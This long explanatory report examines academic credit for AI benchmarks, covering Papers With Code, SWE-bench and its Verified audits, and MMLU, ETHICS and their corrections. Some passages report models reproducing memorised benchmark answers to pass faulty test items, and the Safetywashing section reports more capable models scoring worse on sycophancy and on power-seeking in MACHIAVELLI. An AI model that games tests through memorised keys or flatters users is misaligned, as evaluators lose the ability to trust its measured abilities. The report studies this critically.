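Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets from 2018 with 20 unpopular ones. They found that 35% of the popular datasets had their own public leaderboard, while none of the unpopular ones did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author at a leading company or university, compared with 20% of the unpopular ones. The popular datasets also tended to cover more kinds of task and combine several tests. Launching a dataset as part of a competition made no clear difference. The comparison covered only 40 datasets and doesn't prove that a leaderboard makes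 a dataset popular. Builders who expect their dataset to succeed may also be more willing to set one up.

### The gamble for a benchmark builder

Builders can get a rough idea of what to expect from the 10% figure for language datasets. If papers have used 100 datasets 1,000 times in all, the top ten account for half of the uses and average 50 each, while the other ninety average about 5.6. The average across all 100 is ten uses, but nine out of ten builders will be in the group that averages 5.6.

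The 2018 comparison suggests that builders do not all have the 10% chance of reaching the top group that luck alone would give them. Suppose half of the top ten datasets come from leading institutions, along with 20% of the other ninety, as in Ott and colleagues' samples. Leading institutions then have 5 of their 23 datasets in the top ten, a success rate of 22%, while everyone else has 5 of 77, or about 6%. These figures are rough, because they apply percentages from two samples of 20 to an invented group of 100, but they show how much the odds might differ between a well-known laboratory and an obscure one.

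The number of attempts matters as well. A laboratory that builds five datasets, each with an independent 10% chance of being widely used, has about a 41% chance that at least one will be. A doctoral student who spends two years on a single dataset has only the 10% chance. The student may still get a publication, since acceptance doesn't depend on whether anyone later uses the data, and NeurIPS, for instance, accepted about a quarter of such papers in 2024. For most builders, then, publication is the likelier reward, and a large following is too unlikely to plan a career around.

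A builder whose benchmark has five or six users also has little to gain from fixing its errors for another year, since few people would notice.

### Is use still concentrated?

Both studies of Papers With Code describe a period before ChatGPT, and the field has changed a great deal since. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) analyzed a public registry of 248 benchmarks and datasets for language models as of June 2025. They scored each benchmark on its citations and, with less weight, on its GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark software they like. They then divided each score equally among the benchmark's authors' institutions.

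Of 424 institutions, the leading one accounted for about 31% of the total and the top three for about 49%. Model production was less concentrated, with the most prolific producer making about 17% of the models in their data. Concentration in benchmarks may have fallen slightly over the years, but the estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no change.

These shares are probably less precise than they look. Cebrian and colleagues had a language model name each author's institution from the paper's title and year, and it will have made some mistakes. Their figures are also inconsistent. The main text gives a Gini coefficient of 0.89 for the institutions, but a table of robustness checks starts from 0.675. They also report a concentration index of 0.042, calculated by summing the squares of the shares. A single institution with 31% would add 0.096 to that index. If 0.042 is right,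 no institution can hold more than about 20%.

The scoring method also affects the ranking because it uses logarithms. A benchmark with 10,000 citations counts for only about twice as much as one with 100, so an institution rises mainly by having people on many benchmarks, and a single very highly cited one helps it less. Despite these doubts, a few institutions clearly have far more than an equal share, which would be about 0.24% each. This suggests that concentration has persisted, but it doesn't show exactly how strong it is or whether it is worse than in 2020.

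Benchmarks can now get attention from model announcements as well as from citations. When a company releases a model, it usually announces it with selected benchmark scores, and many more people read these announcements than read conference papers. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 companies and research organisations, and found 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% appeared in the announcements of only one organisation, and 38.5% appeared for only one model.

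A few were much more popular. AIME 2025, the maths exam, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, the tenth most frequent benchmark in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. The Papers With Code data shows a similar pattern, with a handful of tests that nearly everyone knows and a great many that hardly anyone uses. But 71.9% of the benchmarks in the announcements had come out within the previous three years, which suggests that popular tests are replaced quickly.

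Some tests stay in use for years. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists 11 models released between April 2025 and March 2026. The developers of eight of them reported a score on MMLU, a 2020 test of general knowledge, or on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

A mention in an announcement may bring a benchmark's authors fame but no citations, because an announcement is usually a web page without a reference list. Some citations will probably follow when other researchers adopt the test, but nobody seems to have measured how many. Mentions and citations can differ widely, as with AIME, which was written as an exam for school students by people who had no AI paper to promote.

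Companies are also increasingly supplying their own tests. Across all the benchmarks in the announcements, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. The organisations had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they tested their own models, and OpenAI alone highlighted 10 of its own. Academics who hope for this kind of attention are therefore competing with the companies that make the announcements.

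The prospects look worst for safety work, since Baack and colleagues found no benchmark for safety, bias or potential harm in any of the announcements. They left out model cards, the longer technical documents in which companies do report safety results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that developers had used BBQ, a test of social bias, for three of the 11 models it covered. So companies do run safety benchmarks, but they don't advertise the scores as they do for maths or coding. Attention is also very uneven among safety benchmarks, though that evidence comes from citations.

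Finding faults in a popular benchmark did not seem to reduce its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions on many subjects, and concluded that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. By Baack and colleagues' count, more than 60% of the benchmark's appearances in the 2025 announcements came after that review. This is roughly the share one would expect if companies had ignored the review, since it came out just past the middle of the year.

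### The closure of Papers With Code

Meta shut down Papers With Code in July 2025. Codesota, a company that offers a replacement, says in *Papers with Code* (2026) that the address now leads to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and that the leaderboards are gone. Meta does not seem to have given a public reason. The closest thing to an inside account comes from jeffreysmith, a user who says he handled the purchase for Facebook and then managed the team. In the discussion thread *Reviving Papers with Code* (2026), he wrote that the company had abandoned the site's original mission and let it "rot". This is one person's recollection, and it doesn't explain why the company lost interest.

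Hugging Face hosts a public archive of Papers With Code with files from the end of July, so historians can still study the old scores. However, *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reports that some of the information can't be fully recovered, including old benchmark tables and links between papers and independent versions of their code. The archive also can't accept new results. In 2022, Ott and colleagues had advised benchmark builders to set up their leaderboards directly on Papers With Code and to ask other researchers to report scores there. Anyone who followed that advice had to move their leaderboard to another site three years later.

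The site had been useful to thousands of researchers, but it was not clear who should pay for it or what its contributors would get in return. Entering other people's scores did not lead to a paper, which may partly explain why so many results were missing. Ott and colleagues thought conferences and journals should encourage authors to submit their results. A benchmark's authors could benefit from the attention the site brought without helping to run it.

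Something similar happened with Perspective API, a Google tool that many researchers used to measure the toxicity of text. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that had used or studied the tool and found that results had shifted when the model behind it was retrained without notice. They argue that researchers are technically able to build and run such tools themselves, but are held back by how little their field values the work. The history of Papers With Code fits that argument, although a change in one company's priorities could have closed the site even if the field had valued it highly.

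Nielz_r, who works on open-source software at Hugging Face, is now trying to bring the site back and has built a new version at a similar address. AI agents read papers and fill in the leaderboards, doing much of the tedious work that volunteers once did. The results still need checking, and the site's creator was doing that alone when the new version was announced.

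## SWE-bench and what a widely used benchmark brings its authors

SWE-bench is one of the few benchmarks that most of its field came to use. It tests whether an AI system can fix bugs in real software. Carlos Jimenez and John Yang, then students at Princeton, led the team of seven that built it. Within a year, OpenAI had organised a large review of its questions. Jimenez and Yang's work before and after SWE-bench gives some idea of what a successful capability benchmark can bring its authors.

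### How an item works

Programmers who share code on GitHub report faults and request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, someone proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, which often includes tests, short programs that check whether the change works. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from these issues and pull requests. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that had resolved an issue and came with usable tests.

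For each item, the model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It has to edit the code without seeing the tests. Some tests failed before the human programmer's fix and passed afterwards, so they check whether the model has resolved the issue. Others passed both before and after, and they check whether the model has broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of issues it resolves.

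One item comes from Sphinx, a program that generates software documentation. A user had reported that Sphinx formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model the team had trained, received 1,558 lines of input and edited the right function, but its new code behaved as if the setting were always on. One of the tests turns the setting off and compares the documentation with the expected text. SWE-Llama's code failed that test, so the model received no credit for the item.

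The issues, code and tests already existed, so the team didn't have to write 2,294 questions or mark the answers by hand. But programmers had written the tests for each issue to check one particular fix, not every fix that might work, and this caused problems later.

### From an ignored paper to a standard

The team released the benchmark in October 2023. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. According to SWE-bench's *Citations* page, ICLR accepted the paper for its 2024 conference as an oral presentation, which few accepted papers get.

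Few people paid attention to SWE-bench at first, according to Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap*, a podcast interview with Yang from December 2025. This changed in March 2024, when the startup Cognition launched Devin, an AI system for software engineering, and advertised its SWE-bench score. Someone at Cognition had emailed Yang two weeks earlier to say they had a good score. ICLR had already accepted the paper by then, so the authors earned their publication before the benchmark had many users. The benchmark owed much of its later fame to Cognition, which needed a hard test with low scores to demonstrate Devin.

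By August 2024 OpenAI was calling SWE-bench one of the most popular tests of software engineering. Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (March 2026) ranked the SWE-bench paper fifth among the most influential papers from ICLR 2024. Paper Digest, a commercial site, bases its ranking on citations in research papers and patents, so the rank shows that the paper is very highly cited for its year.

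### What followed for the student authors

The SWE-bench website lists a steady series of releases from the team:

| Date | Release | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | SWE-bench Lite | 300 of the original items, for cheaper testing |
| March 2024 | SWE-agent | Software that lets a language model edit and run code |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | 500 items that people have checked, made with OpenAI |
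| October 2024 | SWE-bench Multimodal | 480 issues that include images |
| May 2025 | SWE-smith | A method of generating training tasks |
| July 2025 | mini-SWE-agent | A much shorter version of SWE-agent |
| November 2025 | CodeClash | A contest between models that each maintain their own code |
| May 2026 | ProgramBench | A test of writing whole programs from scratch |

Several follow-ups to SWE-bench led to papers. Yang and Jimenez were joint first authors of SWE-agent, which appeared at NeurIPS 2024 and which Paper Digest ranks eighth among that conference's papers. NeurIPS also singled out SWE-smith, according to *NeurIPS spotlight*, a notice from Princeton's research software engineers. Well-cited follow-ups like these can raise an author's h-index, which further citations to SWE-bench alone would not.

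Some other benefits are harder to count. Wired covered the work in July 2024, and Yang and Jimenez appeared on podcasts. The original paper acknowledged funding from the US National Science Foundation and Oracle. By November 2026, the website's acknowledgments listed Open Philanthropy, AWS, Modal, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of these companies have a conflict of interest because they sell models that appear in the ranking, though there is no sign that either has influenced it.

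The team has also kept control of the ranking. It marks the results it has produced or checked itself, and the default view shows models that were all tested with mini-SWE-agent, so anyone who consults the ranking also sees the team's own software. This kind of upkeep mostly produces blog posts rather than the papers that come from new benchmarks. In November 2025, Yang wrote a post on the team's blog about detecting cheating in submissions. The blog also carries work by newer contributors. *Expanding to JavaScript* (Li and Khatua, 2026), for example, describes extending SWE-smith to a second programming language.

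Jimenez and colleagues presented SWE-bench as easy to refresh with new issues. Three years later, the original set still had 2,294 items, and the new issues had gone into separately named benchmarks such as SWE-bench Multimodal and SWE-bench Multilingual. Changing the original items would make old and new scores impossible to compare, which is a good technical reason to keep them. But one would also expect this pattern if researchers gain more from a new benchmark than from an updated one.

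### How much of this is due to the benchmark?

The follow-up papers depend most clearly on SWE-bench. SWE-agent became known for its SWE-bench score, the team measured SWE-smith's results on SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI would have had no reason to work with the students on Verified if the original benchmark had failed.

The link with their careers is weaker, because both were already doing well. Jimenez's 2024 CV lists papers at ACL, NeurIPS and EMNLP before SWE-bench, and a second place in the Nokia Bell Labs Prize in 2022 for unrelated work. Yang had worked on two earlier benchmarks, WebShop and InterCode, which NeurIPS accepted in 2022 and 2023. Both students had the same established professor as adviser and were working on AI agents just as the subject became fashionable. They might well have published many successful papers without SWE-bench.

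Yang moved from a master's degree at Princeton to a PhD at Stanford, probably too early for SWE-bench's popularity to have helped him. His page, which mentions ProgramBench and so dates from May 2026 or later, describes him as a second-year student. If he started in autumn 2024, he probably applied around the end of 2023, when SWE-bench was new and hardly anyone was using it. The paper itself may have helped his application. Neither Yang on his page nor Jimenez in his CV attributes a job or a university place to the benchmark.

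### Who corrected the items, and who got the credit

OpenAI needed SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking dangerous capabilities, which treats the ability to do software work unaided as one sign of risk. OpenAI was therefore using a capability benchmark to assess safety, and faults in the benchmark could make a model look less capable than it was.

Some items were close to impossible. In one, a user asks why a function ignores its "copy" option. To pass, a model has to make the software display a warning in the exact words that the project's programmers later chose, in a discussion the model isn't given.

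OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company had 93 experienced Python developers check 1,699 SWE-bench items. Three developers checked each item independently, which works out to about 55 checks per developer. The announcement doesn't mention pay, but OpenAI ran the campaign and presumably covered its cost. Few university groups could do the same for a benchmark they had already published.

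The reviewers gave each item two grades from 0 to 3, one for how vague the issue was and one for how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI dropped an item if any reviewer gave it a 2 or a 3, or reported another major problem. This removed about 1,160 items (68.3%), and OpenAI took the 500 items of Verified from the remaining 540 or so. Unfair tests affected 61.1% of the reviewed items, and vague issues affected 38.3%.

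The rule was deliberately strict. If each of the three reviewers had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound item, together they would reject 27% of sound items. So the share of broken items was probably below 68.3%, though still large. OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of Verified. Part of the increase came from Verified's larger share of easy items, but scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the review had removed impossible ones.

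The announcement has 16 authors, including Jimenez and Yang. It thanks the reviewers without naming them, and mentions Tao Lin, who first pointed out many of the faults, in half a sentence of the acknowledgements. OpenAI published the work as a web page rather than a conference paper, and SWE-bench's page for Verified lists the original paper as the one to cite. Researchers who use the corrected version therefore add to the citations of the people who wrote the original paper.

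This isn't unreasonable, since every item in Verified comes from the original. OpenAI's staff also had salaries and didn't need the citations. But a doctoral student who had organised the same review would have had much less to show for it than Jimenez and Yang had for the benchmark. (Some organisations do pay people to maintain evaluations, which comes up later.)

### What was still wrong with Verified

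Verified became a standard part of model announcements. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier, and OpenAI investigated whether the slowdown came from the models or the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 items that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), all of which had passed review by three people in 2024.

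In one case, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the issue. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

The 82 items make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, so the best models had very little room to improve legitimately. Some had apparently solved faulty items by using memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them recalled a detail from the project's later release notes. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models about the items, and all three could reproduce parts of some of them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the full fix for one item from its ID alone.

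OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other companies to do the same. It competes with those companies on the benchmark, so it isn't a neutral judge, but it published enough examples for others to check.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Other researchers had built Pro and used the SWE-bench name without Yang's approval, though he told Latent Space that he didn't mind and that it was a great benchmark. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

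SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its authority but is still in use. In November 2026 the SWE-bench website was still ranking models on it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, labelled the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* but also explained how it runs 484 of the 500 items. The page gave an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the items had errors, which looks low compared with OpenAI's audit.

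### How long the reward lasts

OpenAI decided to drop Verified less than two years after Devin's launch. To see how common this kind of decline is, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks, including SWE-bench, in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and classed 29 of them as saturated.

To calculate their index, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap, square the result, and take the exponential of minus that number. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and they counted a benchmark as saturated at 0.7 or more. On Math-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. That 1-point gap, with an estimated uncertainty of 3.4 points, gives an index of just over 0.9.

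The figure of 29 depends heavily on how they estimated the uncertainty. Their formula uses the square root of the number of questions, so it treats Math-500 as if it had about 22 questions. They chose this so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't look unsaturated purely because of their size. With all 500 questions, the uncertainty would be about 0.7 points and the index about 0.14, which they would class as low saturation. When they used the full number of questions for all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed much the same, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories. The comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more trustworthy than the "nearly half" figure.

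Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend with age wasn't statistically significant by itself, but in a model that included other factors, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Even a popular benchmark may not stay useful for long.

Citations seem to last longer. The paper behind Math-500 had 2,398 citations in Akhtar and colleagues' data, and these stay on its authors' records even though the test can now barely separate the best models. It is less clear whether saturated benchmarks keep gaining citations at the same rate. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant relationship between saturation and citation growth. The weak correlation they did find (0.13) was positive, whereas a negative one would be expected if researchers quickly abandoned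 saturated benchmarks. However, their sample of 60 benchmarks is too small to rule out a moderate effect, and they didn't track citations to the same benchmark before and after it saturated.

Total citations were no better a guide to a benchmark's condition. Highly cited benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but they were also older, and the relationship was no longer significant once the team allowed for age. A committee therefore can't tell from a large citation count whether a benchmark still works. SWE-bench, for example, was fifth in Paper Digest's ranking a month after OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified.

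### A case chosen because it succeeded

SWE-bench is included here only because it succeeded, so it doesn't show what a benchmark usually brings its authors. Suppose that 100 student teams each spend a year on a benchmark, and two of those benchmarks become standards. If only those two teams were interviewed, benchmark building would look like an excellent career move, even though the other 98 teams might each have one little-cited paper or none. The very unequal use of datasets on Papers With Code suggests that real outcomes are similarly lopsided.

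The sample of 60 benchmarks has the same problem. Akhtar and colleagues took most of their candidates from the reports of large AI companies, keeping only those that appeared in at least five. They found others by searching for highly cited papers. They acknowledge that widely adopted benchmarks may be overrepresented, so their results describe how successful benchmarks age and can't show how many benchmarks never gain users.

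Skill doesn't fully explain why some benchmarks become widely used and others don't. Yang had already helped build two benchmarks when SWE-bench came out, and SWE-bench attracted little interest until Cognition chose it for a product launch. To estimate how much a benchmark usually benefits its authors, a study would need to take every benchmark paper that a conference accepted in one year, follow all the authors for several years, and compare them with researchers who wrote methods papers and had similar records beforehand. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

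## MMLU compared with a safety test by the same group and with its own correction

Comparing two papers by the same people is one way to allow for differences in researchers' earlier records. Dan Hendrycks was the first author of both MMLU, which tests knowledge, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, so the two papers allow a rough comparison between a capability benchmark and a safety benchmark. Each paper has seven authors, five of whom worked on both, and both papers appeared at ICLR in 2021. A different group later checked MMLU and published a correction, which gives some idea of how much academic credit researchers can get for checking a benchmark.

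### The two tests

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources such as practice exams. In one maths question, which uses invented units, 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The model must choose whether 42 baps equal 28, 21, 40 or 30 daps. The answer is 40, because 42 baps equal 70 yaps, which equal 40 daps.

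The team designed MMLU to be easy to score. Free-form writing is hard to grade, but a program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key. Testers also don't need to train a model on MMLU first. They show it up to five solved examples and then ask the next question.

MMLU was also well timed, because models were just starting to make progress on it. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while the smaller versions did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. Models still had plenty of room to improve, since the team estimated that experts would score about 89.8%.

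The ETHICS paper, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), came out about a month before MMLU. The benchmark covers justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality, and models have to predict moral judgements that most people share. In an invented example, a man finds a wallet, keeps the cash and posts the wallet back to its owner, and the model gets a point if it classes his behaviour as wrong.

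MMLU's section on moral scenarios includes questions from ETHICS, so anyone who runs all of MMLU also runs a small part of ETHICS.

### The gap in citations

MMLU is very highly cited. In its March 2026 edition, Paper Digest ranked it fourth among the most influential papers of ICLR 2021. This is a rank, not a citation count, and comparing MMLU with ETHICS would require knowing ETHICS's rank too.

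The online catalogue Awesome LLM Papers gives a citation count for each paper, and MMLU's is a little over three times as high as that of ETHICS. This is weak evidence because the catalogue's totals are far below other counts and the two figures come from copies of the site made two months apart. A proper comparison would take both totals from one index on one day. MMLU is probably cited more, but the ratio could be very different from three to one.

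The two papers share a lead author, most of their other authors, a conference and a year, so a famous name or a prestigious venue can't explain much of the gap. But the tests also differ in ways unrelated to safety, so even an exact ratio would be hard to interpret.

Breadth is one of them, since a researcher working on law, medicine or physics can find a relevant section in MMLU, while ETHICS mainly interests people who study moral judgement. ETHICS is also more awkward to use. According to *EALM* (2023), a paper on ethics in conversational search, a common method is to train a model on parts of ETHICS and test it on the held-out items, which is more work than sending questions to a finished model. *EALM* rebuilt the whole dataset in a question-and-answer format because the original structure was inconvenient.

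Companies that developed recent models often reported a score on MMLU or its harder successor, but the announcements that Baack and colleagues examined included no safety benchmarks. This lack of attention may be the disadvantage that safety benchmarks face, or it may just reflect MMLU's convenience. We can't tell which from a single pair of papers.

The tests also overlap, which makes their citation counts harder to compare. ACL Rolling Review advises citing the creators of every part of a composite benchmark, so a careful user of MMLU would also cite ETHICS. Some citations to ETHICS may therefore come from people who were interested only in MMLU. If so, the gap in real use is wider than the gap in citations.

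Chance could also produce a gap of this size. In the conference paper data used earlier, NeurIPS posters had a median of 14 citations and a mean of about 110. If the logarithms of those counts follow a bell curve, two posters picked at random would differ by a factor of 3.3 or more about two-thirds of the time. Papers by the same people in the same year are probably more alike than that, but a threefold difference between them would still not be unusual. Dozens of such pairs would be needed to establish a general pattern.

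### Whether ETHICS measures safety

The comparison also assumes that ETHICS is a safety benchmark, and two of its creators later helped cast doubt on that. Hendrycks and Steven Basart, who worked on both MMLU and ETHICS, also co-wrote *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study led by Basart and Richard Ren. It examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything that tests of general ability don't.

Ren and colleagues first calculated a general capability score for each model. They put the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. A model's capability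 score is the sum of its rescaled results, each multiplied by that benchmark's weight.

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the 26 chat models' scores across the study's 12 benchmarks. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

The next step was to run the same models on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. For *n* models with no tied ranks, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models are in the same order on both measures except that the second and third swap places, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9. If the order is reversed, they add up to 40 and the correlation is −1.

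Ren and colleagues express these correlations as percentages. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Reading questions whose text supplies the answer | 76.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Social bias when the text leaves the answer open | −37.3% |
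| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

More capable models usually did better on ETHICS and worse on MACHIAVELLI. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, while MACHIAVELLI tests what it does, so a well-read model can pass ETHICS and fail MACHIAVELLI. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring, because plausible arguments about what a test measures often turned out to be wrong.

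ETHICS's 82.2% correlation with the general score is high even by the standards of capability benchmarks. If one component captures 70.8% of the variation in 12 rescaled tests, a typical test among them correlates with it at about 84%, the square root of 0.708. ETHICS was not one of the 12, yet it tracks the general score about as closely as they do. The comparison is approximate because the 82.2% is a rank correlation and the 84% is an ordinary one. By the definitions used here, ETHICS looks more like a test of knowledge about morality than a test of harmful behaviour.

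### Objections to the study

A correlation across models doesn't prove that improving one property requires improving the other. Researchers could apply two safety methods to the same model and compare the results on ETHICS. The model's general ability would be roughly the same in both cases, so the comparison might still be informative about safety.

Ren and colleagues reply that such rules are weak in practice, and give BBQ as an example. Its creators presented the disambiguated questions, whose text supplies an answer that a good reader will find, as a contrast to the ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported progress on the disambiguated questions as a safety result. This shows that a benchmark's creators can't control how others use it, though one example doesn't show how common the problem is.

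Another objection is that a property can matter for safety even if it improves with capability. An assistant that can't tell that a request is cruel might help with it by accident. Ren and colleagues accept that some tests that correlate with capability measure something desirable, but argue that larger models will improve on it anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that will persist. That is advice about what to work on, and it doesn't make ETHICS a bad test of what it covers.

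Companies' habits could also explain the correlations. A company with enough money to train a large model can also afford more safety training, so capability and safety scores might rise together without measuring the same thing. However, the results were mostly similar for base models, which haven't yet had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, and this counts against that explanation.

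The figures describe models from 2024 and earlier. Ren and colleagues think some tests that now track capability, such as the language test ANLI, may have measured something separate from capability in older models. The figures for ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI could also have changed since 2024.

### What this means for credit

A safety benchmark that also serves as a capability benchmark can earn citations from people who have no interest in safety. GPQA is probably an example. Its creators wanted hard questions for experiments on how humans can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but Ren and colleagues classed it as a capability benchmark. A company that reports a GPQA score to advertise its model's knowledge of chemistry adds to the citations of a paper written partly for safety reasons. Counting GPQA as safety work therefore makes safety work look well rewarded.

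ETHICS suggests that a benchmark needs to do more than track capability. If ETHICS puts models in nearly the same order as MMLU, a capability researcher who already runs MMLU learns little from adding it. GPQA did add information, because its questions were hard enough to separate good models. A test that duplicates an easier and better-known one may appeal to neither group, since capability researchers don't need it and safety researchers have reason to distrust it.

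The finding also weakens the comparison between MMLU and ETHICS. MMLU is usually classed as a capability benchmark and ETHICS, which came from the same group, as a safety benchmark, but the correlations suggest that both are capability benchmarks. If so, the gap between them does not show how the field rewards safety. MACHIAVELLI would have been a better safety benchmark to compare with MMLU, but it has a different lead author and came out later.

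Ren and colleagues also suggest that researchers might want the safety label for ordinary capability work because it can appeal to funders and make a company look responsible. They don't measure how often either happens. If they are right, the label can bring in grants even when it doesn't bring in citations, and a study of credit based only on citations would leave this out.

### Checking 5,700 questions

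MMLU's correction began outside the academic literature. In 2023 Daniel Erenrich wrote a blog post about errors in the test, and the YouTube channel AI Explained showed several more in a popular video. Gema, Leang and colleagues then reviewed the test systematically in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). Fourteen experts checked 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in total, or about 407 per expert. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, labels each question as sound or identifies what is wrong with it.

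The experts checked whether the question and the options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key matched it. Some faults came from careless copying. In college chemistry, part of a multi-line question could end up as option A, which pushed the real option D off the list. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't there. According to one virology item, the recommended way to prevent Ebola outbreaks is to send the American army to West Africa.

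Virology was the worst subject. Of the questions checked, 57% had faults, and roughly a third had the wrong answer in the answer key. More than 20% of the questions in logical fallacies and college chemistry were also faulty.

Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU have errors, which would be roughly 900 questions. Over 9% of the questions they checked had errors, but they checked 100 from every subject regardless of its size, so they adjusted for this in estimating the rate for the whole test. Suppose a test has one subject with 100 questions, half of them faulty, and another with 900 questions, 5% of them faulty. Checking 100 from each gives an error rate of 27.5%, but only 95 of the 1,000 questions, or 9.5%, are faulty.

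Three of the experts checked the same questions in five subjects, and their agreement on which were faulty ranged from 0.64 to a perfect 1.0. Agreement on virology was 0.67, so its 57% error rate could easily be off by several points, though it would still be very high.

Gema and colleagues also tried using language models to do the checking. The most sensitive setup, with Claude 3 Opus, caught about 84% of the faulty questions but raised so many false alarms that people would still have had to check most of its work. Today's models are much stronger than the 2024 models they tested, so the next correction of this kind may need far fewer than 14 experts.

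### The effect on rankings

Gema and colleagues report that the errors changed the order of leading models. They compared ten models on five of the subjects with many errors, first on all the questions and then on only those without errors. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th place to first.

This is less dramatic than it sounds. The 16th place is from a longer list of models, and among the ten the model was eighth. Only 43 of the virology questions were sound, so each is worth 2.3 percentage points. The four models tied for first answered 40 of them correctly (93%), and the last-place model answered 37 correctly (86%). Three questions separated the best from the worst, so a different sample of questions could have produced another order.

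Some other changes can't be due to the errors. GPT-4 scored 91% on human sexuality with all the questions and 43% with only the sound ones. For removing bad questions to cause that drop in a set of 100, about 84 would have to be faulty, and GPT-4 would have to have been marked correct on all of them. Even virology had only 57 faulty questions. The scores for all questions came from HELM, a Stanford project that tests many models, while the team ran the models on the sound questions itself, so a difference between the two setups is a much more likely explanation.

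The error rate is therefore a more reliable result than the changes in rank, and Gema and colleagues did not show that correcting MMLU would reorder the models on the whole test. But an error rate of 6.49% is still a problem when comparing strong models, because a one-point gap between two of them is far smaller than the share of faulty questions.

In professional law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which suggests that they had memorised the answer key. A model that answers correctly should score lower where the key is wrong.

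### Credit for the correction

The correction did earn its 16 authors academic credit for checking somebody else's test. It appeared as a full paper at the 2025 conference of NAACL, the North American association for research on language processing, well before NeurIPS rewrote its rules to encourage audits. Paper Digest's *Most Influential NAACL 2025 Paper* (2026) ranks it eighth at that conference.

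This is harder to compare with the credit for MMLU. The correction's eighth place at NAACL and MMLU's fourth place at ICLR are positions in different lists, and the rankings don't include the citation totals needed to work out a yearly rate. By March 2026, MMLU had been public for about 66 months and the correction for about 21, so the correction would need just under a third of MMLU's total citations to match its average yearly rate.

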